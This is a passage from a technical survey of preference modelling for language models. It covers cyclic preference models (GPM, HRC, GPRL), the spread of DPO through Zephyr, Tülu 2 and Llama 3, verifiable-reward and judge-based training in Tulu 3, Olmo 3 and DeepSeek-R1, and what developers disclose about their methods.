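Huang and colleagues argue that GPM's weakness is that it uses the same vectors for two jobs, ranking good answers above bad ones and representing cycles. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) gives each response a reward as well as a vector, and adds the two parts of the score:

s(i beats j) = r_i − r_j + (vector score of i against j)

This uses a result from Balduzzi and others' work on games, which showed that any skew-symmetric score splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part. A response's reward is its average score against all responses, and the cyclic part is what remains of the score between two responses after subtracting the difference in their rewards.

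Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 2, B beats C with log-odds of 2, and A beats C with log-odds of 1. If each response's reward is its average log-odds against all three responses, including zero against itself, the rewards are 1, 0 and −1. These rewards predict log-odds of 1, 1 and 2 for the same pairs. Subtracting the predictions from the actual log-odds leaves 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 1 for C against A, which is a perfect cycle. Preferences can therefore have a cyclic part even when one response is the clear favourite and the majority choices form no cycle.

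In HRC, a good answer can beat every member of a cycle if its reward is high enough to outweigh the vector scores. Huang and colleagues claim that GPM cannot guarantee this. The first part of their theorem correctly states that one plane is never enough for such an answer, but two planes can be. The second part states that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. To prove it, they choose a cycle, fix its vectors in advance and show that no further vector beats them all. But a GPM can represent the same cycle with different vectors, and with two or more planes, their construction from the first part gives vectors that a better answer can beat. The claim may hold for more complicated cycles, but this proof does not establish it.

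HRC is also a special case of GPM, apart from the requirement that vectors have unit length, since a reward adds only one plane. Any advantage HRC has must therefore come mostly from being easier to train. In a test on artificial cycles with a fourth, better response, HRC learned to rank the better response first sooner than a GPM with two planes and reached a higher final accuracy. A GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycles, as the first part of the theorem predicts.

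On RewardBench 2, the differences were small:

| Model | Numbers per response | From Gemma 2B | From Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM | 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM | 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC | 2 + 1 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC | 4 + 1 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

With Llama, GPM and Bradley-Terry were nearly tied, and HRC led by less than a point. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties section, where HRC reached 74.51%, against 73.53% for Bradley-Terry. These percentages fit a section of 102 questions, which would make the lead a single question. Changes to HRC's design moved the average by similar amounts. For example, the larger Llama version scored 0.58 points higher when its vectors weren't required to have length one.

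Training also did not fully separate ranking from cycles. Full separation requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part was probably ranking responses too.

For policy training, Huang and colleagues modified SPPO to emphasise the reward at first and gradually give more weight to cyclic preferences. In round t, the method multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 44.8% with the smaller preference model, compared with 40.1% for Bradley-Terry and ordinary SPPO. With the larger preference model, the win rate was 41.9%, compared with 40.6%.

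It is unclear how much of this lead comes from representing cycles. In the first round, the vector part has a weight of zero, so the policy is trained only on the reward. HRC was already ahead of Bradley-Terry in that round, by 3.0 points with the smaller preference model and 1.0 with the larger. The reward part has double weight then, and the reward may also be better because the network learned it alongside the vectors.

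### A separate advantage for each plane

GPO averages over the planes before it updates the policy. The general preference reinforcement learning (GPRL) of Umer and colleagues keeps them separate for longer. It starts from GRPO, but replaces the reward with a response's average score against the rest of the group in each plane. It then rescales these averages within each plane and adds up the results:

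A_l(i) = (s̄_l(i) − mean) / (standard deviation), within plane l

A(i) = Σ λ_l · A_l(i), summed over the planes

The rest of the update is the same as in GRPO.

Suppose four responses have average scores of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 in one plane, which favours long answers. In a second plane, which favours accuracy, they have −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. Adding the scores directly would reward the longest answer. After rescaling, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in the first plane and the reverse in the second. If both planes have the same λ, the advantages cancel, so longer answers are no longer favoured just because the length scores are larger. But if the small differences in the second plane were noise, rescaling would amplify that noise, a problem GRPO already has with small rewards.

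GPRL also checks whether the policy is exploiting one plane. It records each plane's share of the variation in scores at the start of training, then measures the KL divergence of the current shares from the original ones. If three planes begin with a third each and later have 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is 0.46. When the divergence exceeds a threshold, GPRL lowers the weight of the plane whose share has grown, raises the weights of the others and strengthens the KL penalty on the policy.

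Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with GPRL for three passes over the prompts and report a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size reached 41.9%. GPRL with a single plane reached 44.2%, so most of the gain over GRPO came from having more planes. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points. Turning off the monitor lowered it by 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five.

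The comparison with GRPO is the most informative, because the figures for SPPO and GPO are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published and so appear to come from the earlier experiments, which used a different training set-up. GPRL also limited responses during training to 512 tokens, which restricts how much a policy can gain from writing at length. Its answers were the shortest of any method tested with a reward or preference model, and its raw win rate was 48.3%, about the same as GPO had reached with the smaller GPM and much longer answers.

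GPRL's lead was smaller on other benchmarks. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, it scored 38.0 out of 100, compared with 35.4 for GRPO and 37.1 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, every method won less than 1.5% of comparisons, so its results are weak evidence about any of them.

Umer and colleagues also offer a proof that GPRL resists exploitation, which shows that a response that gains in one plane and loses in the others gets a lower advantage if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. This follows from adding up the planes, and a scalar reward that made the same trade-off would also give the response a lower score. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover one starting policy and one set of preference data. A gain of nearly 15 points from changing the preference model is large enough to need confirmation by another group.

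### The cost of flexibility

A more expressive preference model may need more labels. In Bradley-Terry, the predictions for A against B and B against C determine the prediction for A against C. A vector model does not have this constraint, so it learns less about the third pair from labels on the other two. If people's choices are close to Bradley-Terry, the extra flexibility mainly helps the model fit noise. With only one label per pair, a GPM with enough planes could learn cycles that arose by chance as if they were real preferences.

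Ordinary preference data also contain little direct evidence about cycles, so a vector model's predictions for pairs that nobody compared depend on how the network generalises.

Developers could instead choose more carefully which pairs people label. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two language models to find useful pairs. One writes a response, and the other reads it and writes an alternative that makes an ensemble of preference models disagree as much as possible. The first learns to write responses that make disagreement hard to produce, which forces the second to search more widely for alternatives. People could then label these pairs.

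In small experiments with a synthetic annotator, the trained models more often produced pairs on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and its average prediction was wrong. The method was not designed for cycles, which would require several comparisons among the same three responses.

### Vectors for people and for qualities

Other preference models give each person a vector, called an annotator embedding. In a low-rank reward model, each response has a vector v, each person has a vector w, and the person's reward for the response is the inner product w · v. Variational preference learning, a 2024 method by Sriyash Poddar and others, estimates a person's vector from a few of their choices and feeds it to the reward model. In both cases, each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry, but different people can have different rankings.

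Responses A, B and C, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, show how the annotator model differs from GPM. Suppose three annotators have vectors at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. The first annotator's rewards are 0.87 for A, 0 for B and −0.87 for C. The second ranks the responses B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. These rankings produced the Condorcet cycle in the previous section. A GPM trained on the pooled choices would learn that cycle, whereas the annotator model would learn each person's ranking, so a developer could give each of them their favourite response.

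To learn annotator embeddings, developers need several choices from each person and a record of who made each one. GPM needs only the usual anonymous pairs. Annotator embeddings also cannot represent a cycle within one person's choices, such as those Tversky found, unless the person's vector changes between comparisons.

Multi-attribute reward models give a response separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. ArmoRM, for example, combines these scores into one reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that such models usually need annotators to rate each quality, whereas GPM learns its planes from choices between responses. The separate scores are easier to interpret than GPM's planes, since a developer can see whether a response won on accuracy or on style. But if the weights are the same for every response to a prompt, the weighted sum is a single score, which cannot represent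 a cycle of preferences however many qualities it includes.

### A different change from DPO

DPO removes the separate reward model from the classic pipeline but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the single score, whereas GPM gives up the single score but still uses a separate network to judge responses. GPM does not specify how to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues list PPO, iterative DPO, IPO, Nash learning and SPPO as methods that could use its scores. With iterative DPO, for example, GPM's only role would be to choose the winning and losing responses for each new pair.

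Preference embeddings are hard to combine with DPO. A policy gives each response one probability, so DPO's implicit reward is always a single number, not a vector. Learning vectors therefore requires training something in addition to the policy's probabilities, which brings back some of the work DPO was designed to avoid.

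## Which methods developers have used since 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their assistants with a separate reward model and PPO. Several developers who publish their training methods have since replaced PPO, first with DPO and later with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. They kept supervised fine-tuning, and some kept the reward model too.

### From the DPO paper to Zephyr and Tülu 2

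DPO was released on 29 May 2023, and the models that made it popular came more than four months later, according to Lambert's lecture *Life after DPO* (2024). In his textbook, Lambert attributes the delay to the search for the right data and settings, especially the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and had to be surprisingly low. The earlier method SLiC-HF never became popular, which he attributes to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

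Zephyr, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, was the first DPO model to attract wide attention. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, then ran DPO on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings as the labels (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). The peak learning rate for DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs and needed no human annotators. Supervised fine-tuning was still necessary, because a model that went straight from pretraining to DPO performed very poorly.

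Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had learned from human comparisons. On the original AlpacaEval, Llama 2 was slightly ahead, with 92.7% against 90.6%. These scores probably overstate Zephyr's quality, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and had also labelled Zephyr's training pairs. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that Zephyr's AlpacaEval answers were two and a half times as long as GPT-4's. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, 64% of Zephyr's outputs were toxic, compared with none of Llama 2's. Tunstall and colleagues had aimed only for helpfulness and warned that they had not considered safety.

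Ivison and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters and called the resulting models Tülu 2. They were surprised that the settings worked at every size. DPO on the largest model took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1%, but the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, fell from 53.6 to 35.8. The average over seven tests fell by 1.7 points. Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of these comparisons because UltraFeedback contains some of its questions.

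### Free labels for groups with small budgets

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen response and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected response. They picked at random, rather than always using the lowest-rated answer, because they wanted more varied and more difficult pairs.

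GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset matched human preferences fairly well. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on this dataset agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks, which was over 6 percentage points better than earlier open reward models. The paper also reports using its reward models for reinforcement learning, so the dataset was not tied to DPO and does not explain why so many groups chose DPO over PPO.

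Lambert describes a six-week contract for human data, at about $500,000, as a small one. Buyers usually discard more of the early batches than the later ones, and the default terms often forbid them to publish what they make with the data. In his 2024 lecture, Lambert said that DPO had made it much easier to get into alignment research, but that academics still lacked the human data to do RLHF as companies do.

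Developers of open models replaced human annotators with GPT-4 and, separately, PPO with DPO. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained with only the first change, using AI labels with a reward model and reinforcement learning. It scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, well above Zephyr, but its training also used a new preference dataset, so the algorithm may not account for the whole lead.

### Llama 3 combined a reward model with DPO

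For the final version of its Llama 2 chat model, Meta used rejection sampling followed by PPO. For Llama 3, it kept the reward model and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of the following steps:

1. Annotators compare responses from two different models, and sometimes edit the better one to improve it further.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
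3. The best current model writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks one for supervised fine-tuning.
4. DPO trains the fine-tuned model, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Meta trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss but dropped the margin term used for Llama 2, because the margin helped less as the dataset grew. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta discarded pairs in which the annotator saw only a slight difference. It used the newest pairs for DPO, so the responses resembled what the policy would write itself. This similarity had also helped in controlled experiments comparing online and offline training.

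Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways. First, it left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the original loss pushed their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspects this conflict made some models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Second, it added the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that response from becoming less probable.

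Meta used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for DPO, twenty times Zephyr's. Ai2 tried five rates for its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), got the best results with 2 × 10⁻⁶. DPO therefore does not always need the very low rate that first made it work. The best rate probably depends on the model, the batch size and any terms added to the loss.

### Rewards from a program

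Llama 3's developers ran tests on model-written code to filter it before supervised fine-tuning. Such tests can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 trained models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR.

*Olmo 3* (2025) explains how Ai2 checked the answers of a later model, Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs test cases. For instructions with precise constraints, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, small functions check whether the response meets every constraint.

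Ai2 used these rewards in a modified version of GRPO. A group of solutions that are all correct or all wrong provides no training signal in GRPO, so Ai2 discarded such groups and kept sampling until it had a full batch of groups containing both correct and wrong solutions.

It also stopped dividing the advantages by their standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems that are much too hard or much too easy. With eight solutions to a problem, for example, it doubles the advantages when half the solutions are correct and triples them when only one is.

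Ai2 also removed the KL penalty, and with it the reference policy, and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation. The penalty matters less when the reward comes from correctly checking a mathematical answer, because the policy has much less to exploit than it does with a learned reward. However, about a fifth of Olmo 3's prompts were for general chat, where another language model provided the reward and the risk of over-optimisation remains.

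RLVR doesn't need comparisons or use the Bradley-Terry model, but it still needs reference answers and tests. For some of Olmo 3's programming problems, language models generated both a solution and the tests. Ai2 kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This filter would not catch a wrong test that agrees with a wrong solution.

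Ai2 also released a reward model with Tülu 3, although the rewards in RLVR come from checks. Ai2 probably used the reward model to initialise PPO's value network, as in InstructGPT. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* supports this reading, since training the 32-billion-parameter model no longer required a reward model after Ai2 switched to GRPO, which has no value network.

### Preference pairs that nobody judged

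Olmo 3 Think still went through DPO before reinforcement learning, using 200,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response came from Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much weaker model of the same family, so responses were not judged individually. Ai2 calls this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the two responses rather than the quality of either one.

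The chosen responses were no longer good enough to imitate. When Ai2 used them for further supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same responses in DPO, paired with responses from a weaker model, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

Labelling the larger model's response as preferred in every pair keeps DPO's loss but changes what the loss measures. The Bradley-Terry model, on which DPO is based, treats each label as a noisy choice, whereas these labels always favour the same model. DPO tends to overfit unanimous labels, a problem IPO was designed to address, and this may be one reason Ai2 found it had to stop DPO early to get good results.

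In single runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO and RLVR each helped, and worked best together:

| Training stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 |

For the released model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.9% to 50.6%, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.5 points. On IFEval, a test of precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.2. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because Ai2's training prompts used constraints from IFEval.

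### Language models as judges

A program can't check whether advice is sensible or a poem is good. For such answers, developers can use a generative judge, a language model that reads a response and writes a verdict or a score. They often give it a rubric, a list of criteria.

Meta selected training data for Llama 3 by having an earlier version of the model rate general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction-following and tone. It kept examples that got the top rating or that its reward model scored in the top quarter. The two measures often disagreed, and using both identified more of the good examples than using either alone.

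Qwen 3 32B judged Olmo 3's responses to chat prompts, scoring each from 0 to 1. When the dataset included a reference answer, the judge compared the response with it. Ai2 used the scores directly as rewards, without human comparisons or a Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 0.2 between two scores does not correspond to any particular probability that people would prefer one response to the other. Scoring responses one at a time also loses the advantages of comparisons over grades, although a fixed judge does not change its standards during training.

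DeepSeek's R1 model is best known for learning to reason from rule-based rewards, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes two learned reward models. The helpfulness reward model learned from comparisons made by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, and DeepSeek averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It then used these pairs and a pairwise loss to train a network that outputs a single score, which is the design of a Bradley-Terry reward model. The safety reward model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own instead of compared with another.

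Human choices probably still influence chat models used as judges indirectly, since most chat models have had some form of preference training. But the judge's developer made the decisions about that training, and a group that uses another developer's judge may not know whose preferences it has adopted.

### The published recipes side by side

| Model | Year | Who or what ranked the responses | Methods after supervised fine-tuning | Separate reward model | Source |
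|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | people | rejection sampling, then PPO | yes | *Llama 2* |
| Zephyr | 2023 | GPT-4 | DPO | no | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | GPT-4 | DPO | no | Ivison and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | people | DPO, with rejection sampling to supply fine-tuning data | yes | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | a language model | DPO, then RLVR | yes, though checks supplied the rewards | *Tulu 3* |
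| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | reinforcement learning with rules and learned rewards | yes, for helpfulness and safety | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | nobody; the larger model's response always won | DPO, then reinforcement learning with checks and a judge | no | *Olmo 3* |

Lambert also lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. Of the models in the table, only the two Llama models relied on people to rank responses. Developers kept using Bradley-Terry, either in a reward model or in DPO's loss, after they stopped relying on human annotators.

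None of these recipes uses a preference embedding. The reward models at Meta and DeepSeek give each response a single score, and so does DPO's implicit reward. The best open model on RewardBench in May 2024 was a richer type, a pair preference model, but Lambert noted in a lecture that year that its design was not easy to use with RLHF. GPM reads each response separately, which removes part of that difficulty.

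The preference datasets for Zephyr, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 give developers little reason to switch, because none can record a cycle among three responses to the same prompt (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). Zephyr's pairs come from numerical ratings, which always put the responses in some order. Llama 3's annotators compared two responses to a prompt, and any third was an edited response that automatically ranked first. In Olmo 3's pairs, the larger model's response is always the preferred one.

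### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers are still the best descriptions of their preference training. Lambert said in 2024 that RLHF was a key part of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, "both on and off the record". In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described the reward signals in general terms but did not explain how it trained the model on them.

Companies sometimes publish results without describing their methods. In May 2024, a reward model from Cohere scored 71.3 on RewardBench's harder chat section, compared with 65.8 for the best open model. Cohere had given no information about the architecture or training of an earlier version it submitted in March, and outsiders could not tell whether the company's reward model used Bradley-Terry.

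According to Lambert's textbook, nobody outside the companies knows how they balance human and AI preference data for their latest models. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks for a choice, OpenAI might use the choice to train a model or only to evaluate it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a closed developer uses DPO, PPO or a preference embedding. Open models are only partly better documented. As of 2026, none comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

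### Lower cost or better results

Developers mostly said they chose DPO because it required less computation and was easier to use. Tunstall and colleagues stressed that it needed no sampling during training and took only a few hours. Ivison and colleagues chose it for "the simplicity of its implementation". When the team later used PPO, Lambert reported in 2024, a 70-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size barely fitted on 512 TPU cores, the same hardware used to train Tülu 2 with DPO. He summed up the team's view as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

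Meta is the main exception. It tried PPO and other online algorithms for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following precise instructions, but it gave no figures for this comparison. Meta also collected new comparisons in every round and applied DPO to a policy already fine-tuned on responses that a reward model had picked, so the result is weak evidence of how DPO performs on a fixed public dataset.

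Developers later returned to reinforcement learning even though it takes a lot of computing. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. The smaller model's run took about 15 days at first, and better software later cut this to 6. Ai2 used reinforcement learning because it improved results beyond what DPO had achieved. It also kept DPO because DPO made reinforcement learning work better, not to save computing.

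In his textbook, Lambert similarly thinks online reinforcement learning gives slightly better results than direct methods, but that developers still use direct methods widely because they are simple and allow quick experiments with data. He expects the systems companies build for reasoning models to bring reinforcement learning back into preference training. Ai2 has already taken a step in that direction by training Olmo 3 on judged chat responses in the same run as mathematics and code.
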